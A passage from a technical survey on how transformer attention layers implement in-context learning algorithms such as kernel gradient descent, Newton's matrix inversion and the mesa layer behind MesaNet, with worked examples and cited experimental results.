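All models with two or more heads made almost the same predictions. The paper by He and colleagues describes these models as approximating a "debiased" gradient descent predictor. The multi-head models had lower error than the one-head model and nearly the same error as one plain gradient step, as expected when 40 inputs average close to zero. Their error was still higher than that of the best ridge regression. With correlated inputs, the heads learned a preconditioned version of the step.

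Softmax attention also has an advantage over linear attention. Listing every example twice doubles a linear layer's prediction but leaves a softmax head's output unchanged, because the denominator doubles too. The softmax models of He and colleagues accordingly worked on prompts longer than those in training, and their error fell as the prompts grew.

### One head in a long prompt

A second head is unnecessary if the prompt is long and the inputs have mean zero. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, proved a result of this kind by letting the number of examples go to infinity. Write p = ωx_q. The head's output then tends to

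E[y exp(p·x)] / E[exp(p·x)]

where E is the average over the distribution that the examples come from. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance Σ. Weighting each input by exp(p·x) gives another normal distribution, with the same covariance but with its mean moved to Σp. If the labels follow a linear rule w plus independent noise, the limit is therefore

w Σ p = ω · w Σ x_q

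Apart from the factor ω, this is the prediction after one step of gradient descent from zero on the population loss, which is the expected loss over the whole distribution rather than the loss on the N examples in the prompt. The average label no longer contributes because its expected value is zero. If the inputs had mean m, the limit would contain an extra term w·m.

The theorem covers every elliptical distribution, meaning one that becomes symmetric in all directions after a linear change of coordinates. The limit has the same form for all of them, but its positive factor can depend on the query's length relative to Σ, so long queries may receive a different learning rate from short ones. Xu and Fang express the agreement as a cosine similarity that tends to 1, which guarantees only the right sign when the label is a single number. For normal inputs, the factor is constant and the agreement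 is complete. Xu and Fang also bound the expected squared distance between the softmax average and its limit by a constant times 1/N when the scores have a standard deviation of at most about 1.

The single head in the table is consistent with this. Its learning rate is 0.52 × 1.42 ≈ 0.74. An earlier analysis that He and colleagues cite found that, when inputs have d coordinates, ω is 1/√d and μ approaches √d for long prompts, so their product approaches 1. If the product is 1 and Σ is the identity, the limit equals the correct answer w·x_q.

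Xu and Fang also stacked eight such heads with hand-set weights. With a few hundred examples in the prompt, the output was very close to that of eight population gradient steps. Their proof for stacks additionally assumes that the long-prompt limit is equally accurate at every position. But in the causal attention they use, each token attends only to earlier tokens, so attention at the first few examples averages over very few tokens, and their error bound grows towards the start of the prompt.

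### Gradient descent on a function

The results so far make softmax attention imitate linear attention. In *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023) instead kept the nonlinearity and asked what kind of model the layer then fits.

The answer again uses a kernel k(x, x′). In the earlier construction an MLP supplied the features behind it, but the exponential supplies its own. If x is a single number, then

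exp(xx′) = 1 + xx′ + (xx′)²/2 + (xx′)³/6 + …

which is the dot product of the feature vectors (1, x, x²/√2, x³/√6, …) for x and x′. The list of features never ends, and a linear model W on these features would need infinitely many weights.

It's possible to do gradient descent on this model without writing down W. Let φ(x) be the feature vector and f(x) = W·φ(x) the prediction. A gradient step on half the sum of squared residuals, with step size r, adds r Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) φ(xᵢ) to W. Taking the dot product with φ(x) gives the change in the prediction at any point x:

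f(x) ← f(x) + r Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) k(xᵢ, x)

This update, which contains neither W nor φ, is gradient descent on the function f itself, or functional gradient descent. Each step adds to f one copy of the kernel for every example, centred on that example's input and multiplied by its residual.

The kernel makes the step useful for new inputs because it spreads each correction to similar inputs. If we could change f freely at every point, the quickest way to reduce the in-context loss would be to change f only at the examples, which would leave the query's prediction the same. The functions that a kernel can build in this way, with their own measure of length (a norm), form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and the gradient here is defined using that norm.

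### One layer as one functional step

Proposition 1 of Cheng and colleagues states that an attention layer performs this update if its nonlinearity is a kernel. The layer uses k(xᵢ, xⱼ) as the weight on example i, where linear attention uses xᵢ·xⱼ. As before, the keys and query vectors contain only the x part of each token. The only nonzero entry of P W_V is −r in the bottom right corner. The inputs then stay unchanged, and the label slots become

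yⱼ ← yⱼ − r Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

with the sum over the context examples only. The claim is that after ℓ layers the slot of context example j holds yⱼ − f_ℓ(xⱼ) and the query's slot holds −f_ℓ(x_q), where f_ℓ is the function after ℓ functional gradient steps from f₀ = 0.

The proof is the induction used for stacked linear layers, with k in place of the dot product. If the claim is true after ℓ layers, the next layer changes slot j to

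yⱼ − f_ℓ(xⱼ) − r Σᵢ (yᵢ − f_ℓ(xᵢ)) k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = yⱼ − f_{ℓ+1}(xⱼ)

The query's slot changes in the same way, with zero in place of yⱼ. The argument makes no assumption about the data, and r can differ between layers. (Cheng and colleagues define their gradient to have length one, so the matching r in their statement depends on the prompt. With r fixed in the weights, the layer takes ordinary gradient steps on every prompt.)

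For the kernel x·x′ and r = η/N, this is the linear construction again.

Cheng and colleagues extended the result to several heads with different nonlinearities. The sum of two kernels is a kernel, so a layer with one linear head and one exponential head can take functional gradient steps for the combined kernel. Each head can also first apply its own linear map to the inputs, for instance to restrict the head to some of the coordinates.

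### Matching the kernel to the data

The kernel determines the answer that the layers converge to. In the running example, they converge to 4, the correct prediction, with the linear kernel and to 5.72 with the exponential kernel. Both final functions fit the two examples exactly, but the exponential one curves upwards between them and the query. The exponential kernel would be a better choice for labels from a curved function.

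Proposition 2 makes this precise for labels from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. In this case the values have mean zero, and the covariance of the values at x and x′ is k(x, x′). A linear rule with independent standard normal weights is an example, with k(x, x′) = x·x′. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the context inputs, κ the vector of kernel values between those inputs and the query, and Y the vector of context labels. The standard formula for conditional normal distributions gives the best possible prediction in mean squared error, the Bayes-optimal one:

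κᵀ K⁻¹ Y

The layers approach this value. Each layer multiplies the vector of label slots by I − rK, so after ℓ layers the query's slot contains

−r κᵀ [I + (I − rK) + … + (I − rK)^{ℓ−1}] Y

If K is invertible and r is less than 2 divided by K's largest eigenvalue, the sum in brackets is a geometric series that converges to K⁻¹/r. The slot therefore converges to the negative of the Bayes-optimal prediction.

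This optimality requires infinitely many layers. Cheng and colleagues point out that a different nonlinearity might do better with three or four layers. They tested this by training transformers with one to eight layers, using linear, ReLU, exponential and softmax attention, where ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero. The inputs lay on the unit sphere, and the labels came from three processes.

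| Process behind the labels | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| linear | 3 layers | linear attention most accurate, leaving softmax aside |
| ReLU | 3 layers | ReLU attention most accurate, leaving softmax aside |
| ReLU | 14 examples, 1 to 8 layers | the gap between ReLU attention and the optimum did not close with depth |
| exponential | 3 layers, 6 or more examples | softmax more accurate than exponential |
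| exponential | 14 examples, 6 or more layers | softmax and exponential almost equal |
| exponential | 6 examples, 5 or more layers | exponential most accurate |

The proposition doesn't cover the ReLU rows, because the ReLU of a dot product isn't a kernel. Its matrix K can have negative eigenvalues, so Cheng and colleagues had to reverse the signs of those eigenvalues to obtain a valid covariance for the labels. They suspect a single head can't easily reproduce this sign reversal, which would explain the remaining gap.

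A two-head model with one linear and one exponential head did as well as the linear one-head model on linear labels and as well as the exponential one-head model on exponential labels. It beat both one-head models on a process that was linear in two coordinates and exponential in the other three. Cheng and colleagues trained new weights for each process, so these results show what the architecture can fit, but not that one trained network can use the right kernel for each prompt.

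The paper also shows that, under symmetry assumptions on the data, the functional gradient construction is a stationary point of the training loss if the upper left block of P W_V stays at zero. This extends the results of Ahn and colleagues from linear to nonlinear attention. Without the restriction, there is a stationary point that also transforms the inputs between steps, much as GD++ does. In the experiments, training consistently reached weights of the predicted form.

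### The softmax denominator

Unlike exponential attention, softmax attention divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials. This division breaks the symmetry that every kernel must have as a dot product of feature vectors. In the running example, x₁ has a score of 1 with both inputs, so its attention weight on x₂ is 0.5. But x₂ has a score of 1 with x₁ and 2 with itself, so its weight on x₁ is only 0.27. Adding an example to the prompt also changes the softmax weights, whereas k(x, x′) depends only on x and x′.

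Cheng and colleagues handle this by separating the denominator from the kernel. A softmax layer with the weights of Proposition 1 performs the update

f(x) ← f(x) + r τ(x) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) k(xᵢ, x), where τ(x) = 1 / Σⱼ k(xⱼ, x)

and k is the exponential kernel. They note that τ is the only difference from a functional gradient step. It gives each point its own step size, which is small where many examples are similar to x.

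With r = 1, the first softmax layer in the running example predicts 2.88, leaving residuals of −0.5 and 0.27. A second layer adds their weighted average to the prediction, giving 3.06, which is already above the largest label. Only the first layer averages labels. Later layers average residuals, which can push the prediction beyond the range of the labels. With further layers, the prediction converges to 3.65.

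The denominator also keeps the steps stable. If D is the diagonal matrix of the denominators at the context inputs, a softmax layer multiplies the label slots by I − rD⁻¹K. Each row of D⁻¹K contains positive weights that sum to one, and the eigenvalues of the matrix lie between 0 and 1. Any r between 0 and 2 therefore drives the residuals towards zero on every prompt with distinct inputs. Without the denominator, the running example diverges for r above 0.23, and longer prompts or larger inputs lower that limit.

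But a deep softmax stack converges to a different prediction, τ(x_q) κᵀK⁻¹DY instead of κᵀK⁻¹Y, which generally isn't Bayes-optimal even on data from the exponential process. The two predictions agree if the denominator is the same at every input and at the query. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, this is nearly true with many examples, but not with a few. This fits the experiments, where softmax did well with few layers and many examples but fell behind exponential attention with more layers and six examples. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that softmax attention implements an algorithm that takes fewer steps but makes poorer use of a small sample.

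*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) interprets the denominator as part of the learning rate and applies the idea to classification. Each label is now a vector of length C, the number of classes, with a one for the example's class and zeros elsewhere. The model computes one number per class and turns these numbers into probabilities with a softmax separate from the one inside attention. The loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class.

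Its gradient with respect to the class scores is the predicted probabilities minus the label vector. From a zero start, every predicted probability is 1/C. That constant adds the same amount to every class score of the query, and the final softmax ignores such shifts. After one functional gradient step, the class scores are therefore equivalent to

(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x_q)

with n examples in the prompt. This is the same sum as for regression, although the loss is different. (Other convex losses need constructions of their own.)

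If all inputs have length one, the exponential of a dot product is proportional to a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which decreases with distance. The width σ determines how quickly. One softmax head then takes a gradient step with this kernel and the learning rate

η = c / (average of k(xᵢ, x_q) over the examples)

where c is a constant in the weights. Dragutinović and colleagues call it a context-adaptive learning rate. It depends on the query as well, which makes the algorithm unusual. An ordinary gradient step produces one model that can answer any query, whereas here each query gets its own step size. In classification this matters less than it might seem. Multiplying all class scores by a positive number changes the model's confidence but not the class it ranks first.

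They tested the construction on five classes, each made up of the points on the unit sphere closest to one of five randomly drawn centres. Each prompt had 100 examples, 20 from each class. With five-dimensional inputs, a trained softmax layer made nearly the same predictions as one adaptive step with the best-fitting c and σ. In some training runs, the layer instead attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their classes. Such a head works much like the negative heads that He and colleagues found in regression.

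To separate the effects of kernel width and learning rate, Dragutinović and colleagues compared the trained softmax layer with models that lacked one or both:

| Model | Fitted kernel width | Adaptive learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear attention | no | no | worse than full softmax |
| softmax attention with σ² = 1 | no | yes | adaptive rate helped little |
| RBF gradient step | yes | no | accuracy close to full softmax, but higher loss |
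| softmax attention | yes | yes | best overall |

So the fitted width accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The adaptive rate mainly improves the confidence of the predictions, as expected, since it can't change which class ranks first.

### A dual model for any softmax head

The last two constructions choose the attention weights and assume tokens of the form (x, y). Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, drop both restrictions. They use the exponential kernel to extend the dual form to a softmax head with arbitrary weights. Their dual model is f(z) = Wφ(z), where φ is the feature map of the exponential kernel, and its loss is

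L(W) = −(1/(ηD)) Σᵢ vᵢᵀ W φ(kᵢ)

Here D is a number, and vᵢ and kᵢ are the usual values and keys. In the simplest case the sum covers only the context and W starts at zero. One gradient step with learning rate η gives W = (1/D) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ. Applying this W to φ(q) gives

(1/D) Σᵢ vᵢ exp(kᵢ·q)

which is the softmax output if D is the sum of the exponentials.

This removes the approximation that Dai and colleagues needed when they dropped the softmax, but the other weakness of their argument remains. The loss has the same form as −vᵀWk, so it too exists for any weights. D also depends on q, although Ren and Liu call it a constant, so each query needs its own loss function. The cross-entropy step avoids the problem of a loss that exists for any weights, because its loss is defined independently of the layer.

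Ren and Liu use the dual model mainly to find ways to change attention. Since the loss has no minimum, they add a penalty on the size of W, which in the attention layer reduces the weight on the query's own token. In their linear regression experiments, the penalty made the trained layer worse. Reversing its sign made training faster, with about the same final error as ordinary attention. Adding a small MLP to the keys helped more. A two-layer version started slowly but ended with a lower error than the unmodified layer.

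## Newton iterations and closed-form regression solvers

Gradient steps only approach the least-squares answer, whereas a statistics textbook simply writes it down. Put the context inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y. The weights that minimise the sum of squared errors plus a ridge penalty λ‖w‖² are

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

From here on, S stands for XᵀX = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, without the division by N used earlier. In the running example, S = [2, 1; 1, 1] and Xᵀy = (5, 3). With λ = 0, the inverse is [1, −1; −1, 2], and multiplying it by (5, 3) gives the true rule, (2, 1).

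A fixed preconditioner can't replace this inverse, because S depends on the prompt and the network's weights are fixed. The network has to compute the inverse during the forward pass, using layers that mostly multiply and add.

### Adding one example at a time

Akyürek and colleagues used the Sherman–Morrison formula of 1950. If we already have the inverse of a symmetric matrix A, the formula gives the inverse after adding one outer product:

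(A + x xᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹x)(xᵀA⁻¹) / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x)

The denominator is a single number, so the only division left is an ordinary one. The calculation starts from A = λI, whose inverse is I/λ, and adds the inputs one by one. With λ = 1, the running example goes as follows:

| Examples included | Inverse | Weights | Prediction for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | [1, 0; 0, 1] | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ | [0.5, 0; 0, 1] | (1, 0) | 1 |
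| x₁ and x₂ | [0.4, −0.2; −0.2, 0.6] | (1.4, 0.8) | 3 |

The last prediction is below 4 because the ridge penalty shrinks the weights. With λ = 0.01, the same two updates give 3.99. But λ can't be zero, since I/λ would be infinite.

Their Theorem 2 states that a transformer can make one such update, and predict with the result, using a constant number of layers and a width of order d², where d is the number of input coordinates. The theorem covers only the update from I/λ to the second row of the table, and n examples need n groups of layers in sequence. The proof chains more than a dozen of the mov, mul, div and aff operations from their gradient construction, at one layer each, so 40 examples would take roughly 500 layers. Later groups would also have to keep a running sum of the yᵢxᵢ, which a single example doesn't require.

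The div operation divides by the denominator. It relies on layer normalisation, which is the only part of a standard transformer layer besides the softmax that divides by a number computed from the data.

The width is of order d² because each token carries whole d × d matrices. The layout in the proof uses 3d² + 5d + 3 entries per token, which is 235 for 8 coordinates and 851 for 16. When Akyürek and colleagues trained networks of different widths, 16 and 32 entries per token were enough to nearly match ridge regression on problems with 8 and 16 coordinates, respectively. They concluded that trained networks use the space more efficiently than the construction in their proof.

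### Newton's iteration for an inverse

It is also possible to invert without dividing at all. The number 1/s is the root of f(m) = 1/m − s, and Newton's method for finding roots replaces a guess m with

m − f(m)/f′(m) = 2m − s m²

For s = 4 and a first guess of 0.2, this gives 0.24, then 0.2496, and so on towards 0.25. The version for matrices, which Schulz published in 1933, has the same form:

M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_k S M_k

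Measure the error of M_k by E_k = I − S M_k, which is zero when M_k is the inverse. Then

E_{k+1} = I − 2S M_k + S M_k S M_k = (I − S M_k)² = E_k²

Each step squares the error. A common starting point is M₀ = αS with a small positive number α. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s, the initial error is then 1 − αs², and the iteration converges if this error lies between −1 and 1 for every nonzero eigenvalue.

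In the running example, S has eigenvalues 2.62 and 0.38. With α = 0.2, the initial errors are −0.371 in the fast direction and 0.971 in the slow one. The fast direction's error is below 0.001 after three steps. The table compares the error in the slow direction with that of plain gradient descent at η = 1, which multiplies the error by 0.809 per step.

| Step | Slow error, Newton | Slow error, descent | Prediction, Newton | Prediction, descent |
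|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.971 | 1 | 5.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.942 | 0.809 | 3.64 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 0.888 | 0.655 | 4.13 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0.789 | 0.530 | 4.18 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 0.623 | 0.428 | 4.15 | 4.06 |
| 5 | 0.388 | 0.347 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| 6 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 4.04 | 4.06 |
| 7 | 0.023 | 0.227 | 4.01 | 4.05 |

Newton's iteration is behind gradient descent in the slow direction until the sixth step. Each step squares the remaining error, and while the error is close to 1, squaring only roughly doubles its distance from 1 (0.029, 0.058, 0.112). The length of this slow phase grows with the logarithm of the condition number κ. After that, the number of correct digits doubles with every step. To reach error ε, Newton's iteration needs on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) steps, while gradient descent needs κ log(1/ε). Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that GD++ has the same rate as Newton's iteration.

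Some of the delay comes from starting at αS, which effectively squares the condition number. If the iteration starts at M₀ = ½I instead, the slow error begins at 0.809 and is 0.809 to the power 2ᵏ after k steps, so k Newton iterations produce exactly the weights that 2ᵏ gradient steps would. But αS is safer when there are fewer examples than coordinates, because S then has eigenvalues of zero. In those directions, the iteration would double ½I at every step without limit, whereas αS starts at zero and stays there.

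### One attention layer per iteration

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can run k of these iterations. The width is proportional to d rather than d², because no token ever holds the matrix M_k. Each input's token holds only xⱼ and the product M_k xⱼ. Let the keys and values both be M_k xᵢ and let the query vector be xⱼ. Since M_k is symmetric, linear attention then computes

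Σᵢ M_k xᵢ (M_k xᵢ · xⱼ) = M_k S M_k xⱼ

which is the term to subtract from 2M_k xⱼ.

In the running example, the second input is x₂ = (1, 1). With M₀ = 0.2S, the two tokens hold M₀x₁ = (0.4, 0.2) and M₀x₂ = (0.6, 0.4). Their dot products with x₂ are 0.6 and 1, so attention returns 0.6·(0.4, 0.2) + (0.6, 0.4) = (0.84, 0.52). Subtracting this from 2M₀x₂ = (1.2, 0.8) gives M₁x₂ = (0.36, 0.28).

The layers in the proof use ReLU attention, and a pair of heads with opposite signs recovers the plain dot product, because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. Attention subtracts half of M_k S M_k xⱼ from M_k xⱼ, and the MLP doubles the result. The first three layers compute M₀xⱼ, and the last five combine the products with the labels and apply the resulting weights to the query. The proof lets every token attend to the whole prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the networks that Fu and colleagues trained,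 which used softmax attention with causal masking.

The number α is part of the network's weights, so one value has to work for all prompts. If every input in the running example doubled, the largest eigenvalue would quadruple, its square would grow sixteenfold, and the iteration with α = 0.2 would diverge. A smaller α is safer and costs about one extra layer each time it is halved. (The paper's description of the algorithm sets α to 2/‖SSᵀ‖, which is exactly the limit. The error in the largest eigenvalue's direction then starts at −1 and stays at 1. The theorem itself only asks for some positive α.)

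*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result with linear attention alone. The network uses 3 + T layers for T iterations, with two heads per layer and a width of 4d + 3. Each token holds one column of the matrix, and the input must contain three identity matrices next to the data. One iteration takes two layers for a general square matrix and one for a symmetric matrix such as S. An earlier construction by some of the same researchers needed thirteen layers.

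### Do trained networks use Newton's iteration?

Fu and colleagues argue that Newton iterations describe trained transformers better than gradient descent does. They trained a 12-layer network in the set-up of Garg and colleagues, with 20-coordinate inputs and up to 40 noiseless examples. To get a prediction from every layer, they froze the network and retrained only its final readout on each layer's activations. They then found how many steps of a known algorithm produced errors most similar to each layer's.

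Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers corresponded to hundreds of steps. The second trend largely follows from the first, because k Newton iterations make about as much progress as roughly 2ᵏ gradient steps.

A second test used badly conditioned inputs. Half the eigenvalues of the input covariance were 100 and half were 1, and the eigenvectors were redrawn at random for every prompt, so a fixed preconditioner could not help. The trained network still matched 21 steps of Newton's iteration, the same number as for well-conditioned inputs, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge.

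This is strong evidence that the network was not taking one plain gradient step per layer. The case for Newton's iteration in particular is weaker:

- BFGS, a method that builds up an estimate of the curvature from successive gradients, showed the same linear trend. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method.
- GD++ converges equally fast and uses only attention layers of the gradient-descent type. A footnote in the paper acknowledges this later result.
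- The construction performs one iteration per layer and the trained layers seemed to perform three.

The last mismatch is larger than it looks, because three Newton iterations raise the highest power of S in the result more than one linear attention layer can. Each iteration roughly doubles that power, so three multiply it by about eight. A linear attention layer multiplies three quantities together, so it can at most roughly triple the power. Three exact iterations in one layer would therefore have to use the softmax or the MLP, and the proof includes no construction for that.

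Comparing errors can also mislead. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same task, and its error curve looked most like that of five Newton iterations. But the LSTM was more accurate on recent examples than on early ones, while Newton's iteration treats all examples alike. The LSTM behaved more like gradient descent on one example at a time.

With d = 20 coordinates, trained single-head networks of width 32 or 64 could reproduce least squares, but narrower ones failed. This agrees with the theorem and is consistent with a required width proportional to d. Both widths are far below the 400 entries in a full 20 × 20 matrix.

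Giannou and colleagues trained linear attention networks of one to six layers on problems with 10 coordinates and 50 examples. The predictions fell between those of Newton's iteration and a third-order variant,

M_{k+1} = M_k (3I − 3S M_k + (S M_k)²)

which cubes the error at each step. Counting powers makes this plausible. Given a symmetric matrix, two linear attention layers can reach its 9th power, against the 7th for two Newton iterations and the 17th for two third-order ones. However, when they moved one coordinate of the query far outside its training range, the predictions no longer followed the linear rule. Either iteration would have produced a prediction linear in the query, so the trained networks were doing something else that agreed with them on familiar inputs.

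### Newton's method for logistic regression

Linear regression needs only one inverse per prompt. Classification is harder because its loss has no closed-form minimum. Giannou and colleagues treat labels of +1 and −1 with the regularised logistic loss

f(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + (μ/2)‖w‖²

Newton's method for minimising a function multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For least squares the Hessian is S/N whatever the weights, and one full step lands on the minimum. For the logistic loss it is

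H = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ + μI

where pᵢ is the probability that the current w assigns to the wrong label of example i. H changes whenever w does, so every step of the method needs a new inverse.

Their network carries out a step in this order:

1. ReLU MLPs approximate the pᵢ, and linear attention combines them with the inputs to form the gradient g and the matrix H.
2. The iteration for matrices inverts H.
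3. More ReLU layers approximate the step size, 2√μ / (2√μ + √(gᵀH⁻¹g)). It is small far from the minimum and close to 1 near it, which guarantees convergence from any start.

Each Newton step takes 11 + 2k layers, where k is the number of iterations used to compute the inverse. This number grows only logarithmically with the condition number. The number of Newton steps needed for error ε is a constant plus a multiple of log log(1/ε), even though each step is slightly inaccurate.

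The construction has modest depth, but its width bound is large, of order d(1 + μ)⁶/(ε⁴μ⁸). With μ = 0.1, the value in Giannou and colleagues' experiments, and an error of 0.01 per step, that comes to about 2 × 10¹⁶ entries per coordinate before any constant factor. The bound is this large because the MLPs have to approximate smooth functions with piecewise linear ones, and the square root in the step size magnifies small errors. Nobody claims that this width is necessary. A trained transformer of width 32 approximated the Newton solution on five-dimensional problems in far fewer layers than the construction would take. However, it had been trained to output that solution, so the experiment doesn't show that a network trained only to predict labels would find Newton's method.

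### The mesa layer

One can also change the attention layer itself rather than add depth or width to solve a regression. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, designed the mesa layer, which does the whole computation at once. They took the term "mesa-optimization" from earlier work on AI safety and use it for an optimisation process that a network acquires through training. The mesa layer instead has the optimisation built in by design.

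At token t, the layer finds the matrix W that minimises

½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − W kᵢ‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖²

over all tokens i up to t, and outputs W qₜ. The delta rule takes one gradient step on the error for the newest pair, whereas this layer fits all pairs so far and fits them exactly. The solution is

W = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The first factor in the mesa layer's formula is the fast weight matrix of linear attention. When λ is very large, the second factor is nearly I/λ, so the layer approximates linear attention scaled by 1/λ. In the running example, with inputs as keys and labels as values, linear attention returned 11 for the query and one pass of the delta rule returned 3.5. The mesa layer's output approaches 4 as λ approaches zero.

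The 2023 version updates the inverse with the Sherman–Morrison formula each time a token arrives. The theorem of Akyürek and colleagues uses the same arithmetic, but here the program executes it directly, so one layer is enough for n examples.

The same paper shows how a stack of ordinary linear attention layers can approximate the result by working on the query instead of the weights. Write A for S + λI, rescaled so that its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2. Then

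A⁻¹x_q = x_q + (I − A)x_q + (I − A)²x_q + …

An attention layer can multiply a vector z by S, since S z = Σᵢ xᵢ(xᵢ·z), so each layer can add one more term of the series. A single gradient step with the transformed query then gives the ridge prediction. The series needs less memory than Newton's iteration but reduces the error by only a constant factor per layer.

The 2023 paper compared the layers on sequences from artificial dynamical systems, each with its own random rule for moving from one state to the next. One mesa layer did far better than one linear attention layer, and a six-layer linear attention network nearly matched it. A network with one softmax layer followed by one mesa layer had the lowest error of all the models tested, including softmax transformers with seven attention layers. The tasks suited this network well because softmax attention can easily pair each state with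 the next, and least squares is then the right method for a linear system.

### MesaNet

The layer had two problems in language modelling. Each Sherman–Morrison update needs the previous inverse, so the layer, like the first DeltaNet layers, was hard to train on many tokens in parallel. The recursion also becomes numerically unstable if the influence of old tokens fades, although such fading helps on text. At 400 million weights, the original layer was already ten times slower to train, and the lack of fading raised its perplexity by about 23%.

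Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, solved both by no longer storing an inverse. Their layer keeps two running sums:

G ← γₜG + βₜ vₜkₜᵀ and H ← γₜH + βₜ kₜkₜᵀ

The layer computes the gates γₜ and βₜ from the current token, as in Gated DeltaNet. For each token, it solves (H + Λ)q* = qₜ, where Λ is a learned diagonal penalty, and outputs G q*.

It solves these equations with the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess along a series of search directions and uses H only to multiply vectors. In the running example without a penalty, the equation is S q* = (1, 2). Starting from zero, the first step gives q* = (0.5, 1) and a prediction of 5.5, which happens to match the prediction after one plain gradient step. The second step gives q* = (−1, 3) and the exact prediction, (5, 3)·(−1, 3) = 4. With exact arithmetic, the method needs at most as many steps as there are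 coordinates.

Multiplying a vector by H is again linear attention, with the keys also used as values. Existing parallel algorithms for linear attention therefore apply to every step of the solver, and training speed was competitive with that of other recurrent layers and of transformers.

The team trained models with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens of text, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. All models had the same structure apart from the layer that mixes tokens, and each had its own tuned learning rate. These are some of the results, with Mamba2, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet as recurrent rivals:

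| Model | Perplexity on government reports (lower is better) | Reasoning over longer text, % | Recall from the text, % | Word unscrambling with 100 examples, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 10.42 | 41.62 | 37.67 | 4.19 |
| DeltaNet | 10.02 | 43.86 | 40.46 | 7.93 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 9.88 | 44.84 | 39.54 | 8.90 |
| MesaNet | 9.80 | 45.03 | 41.79 | 10.10 |
| Transformer | 9.69 | 45.54 | 52.27 | 6.98 |

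MesaNet beats the other recurrent models in every column, but often only slightly. Its average perplexity over six collections of text was 13.79, against 13.87 for Gated DeltaNet, the layer type in Qwen3.5. Its advantage is clearer on unscrambling, where the model has to learn a task from examples in its prompt. MesaNet trails the transformer on translation from examples. It trails by the most on recall, the usual weakness of models with a fixed-size memory, even though it solves the regression exactly.

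The MesaNet team found that their model had about the same average perplexity as the transformer, but MesaNet predicted better in roughly the first 500 tokens of a sequence and the transformer predicted better after that. As a control, the team also tested a transformer whose attention reached back only 1,024 tokens. It beat most of the recurrent models on perplexity and stayed competitive on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, so good perplexity on long texts doesn't prove that a model uses distant information.

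The exact solution requires more computation. With k solver steps, a mesa layer needs roughly k times the arithmetic of linear attention, and the models in the table used 30 steps. Text generation was still about as fast as with other recurrent layers, because most of the generation time is spent moving data in memory. The second matrix, H, adds less than 1% to the total memory.

Most tokens don't need 30 steps. When von Oswald and colleagues let the solver stop once its remaining error fell below 10⁻⁴, the average dropped to about 9 steps with no loss in performance. Using fewer steps for every token hurt performance, mainly late in a sequence. In almost every layer, one or two heads had a condition number that kept growing with the length of the text, while it stayed low in the others. This layer can run more steps on badly conditioned prompts, whereas a stack of constructed layers has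 the same depth for every prompt.

The team still calls the extra computation MesaNet's biggest shortcoming. The heads that need the most conjugate gradient steps are often those that barely reduce the weight of old tokens, and the Sherman–Morrison update is stable when that weight is not reduced. The team therefore suggests training with the conjugate gradient method and switching back to Sherman–Morrison when the model generates text, but has not tested this.

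## Ridge, Lasso, logistic regression and choosing between algorithms

Most of the constructions so far depend on the squared error, whose derivative with respect to the prediction is the prediction minus the label. Other losses have nonlinear derivatives, and the Newton construction for logistic regression needed very large MLPs to approximate them. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already used attention heads for this approximation, which gave a single method for implementing many textbook algorithms.

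### A gradient step on any convex loss

Write ℓ(s, y) for the loss when the prediction is s and the label is y, and ℓ′ for its derivative with respect to s. The gradient of the average loss over the context examples is

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ′(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) xᵢ

Bai and colleagues approximate ℓ′ by a sum of M simple functions,

ℓ′(s, y) ≈ Σₘ cₘ ReLU(aₘs + bₘy + hₘ)

and give each term its own attention head. Their layers use ReLU attention, in which example i gets the weight ReLU(kᵢ·q)/N. Each token holds an input, its label, a copy of the current implicit weights w, the constant 1, and a marker that distinguishes context examples from the query. In head m,

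- the query vector is (aₘw, bₘ, hₘ)
- the key is (xᵢ, yᵢ, 1)
- the value is −ηcₘxᵢ, placed where the token stores w

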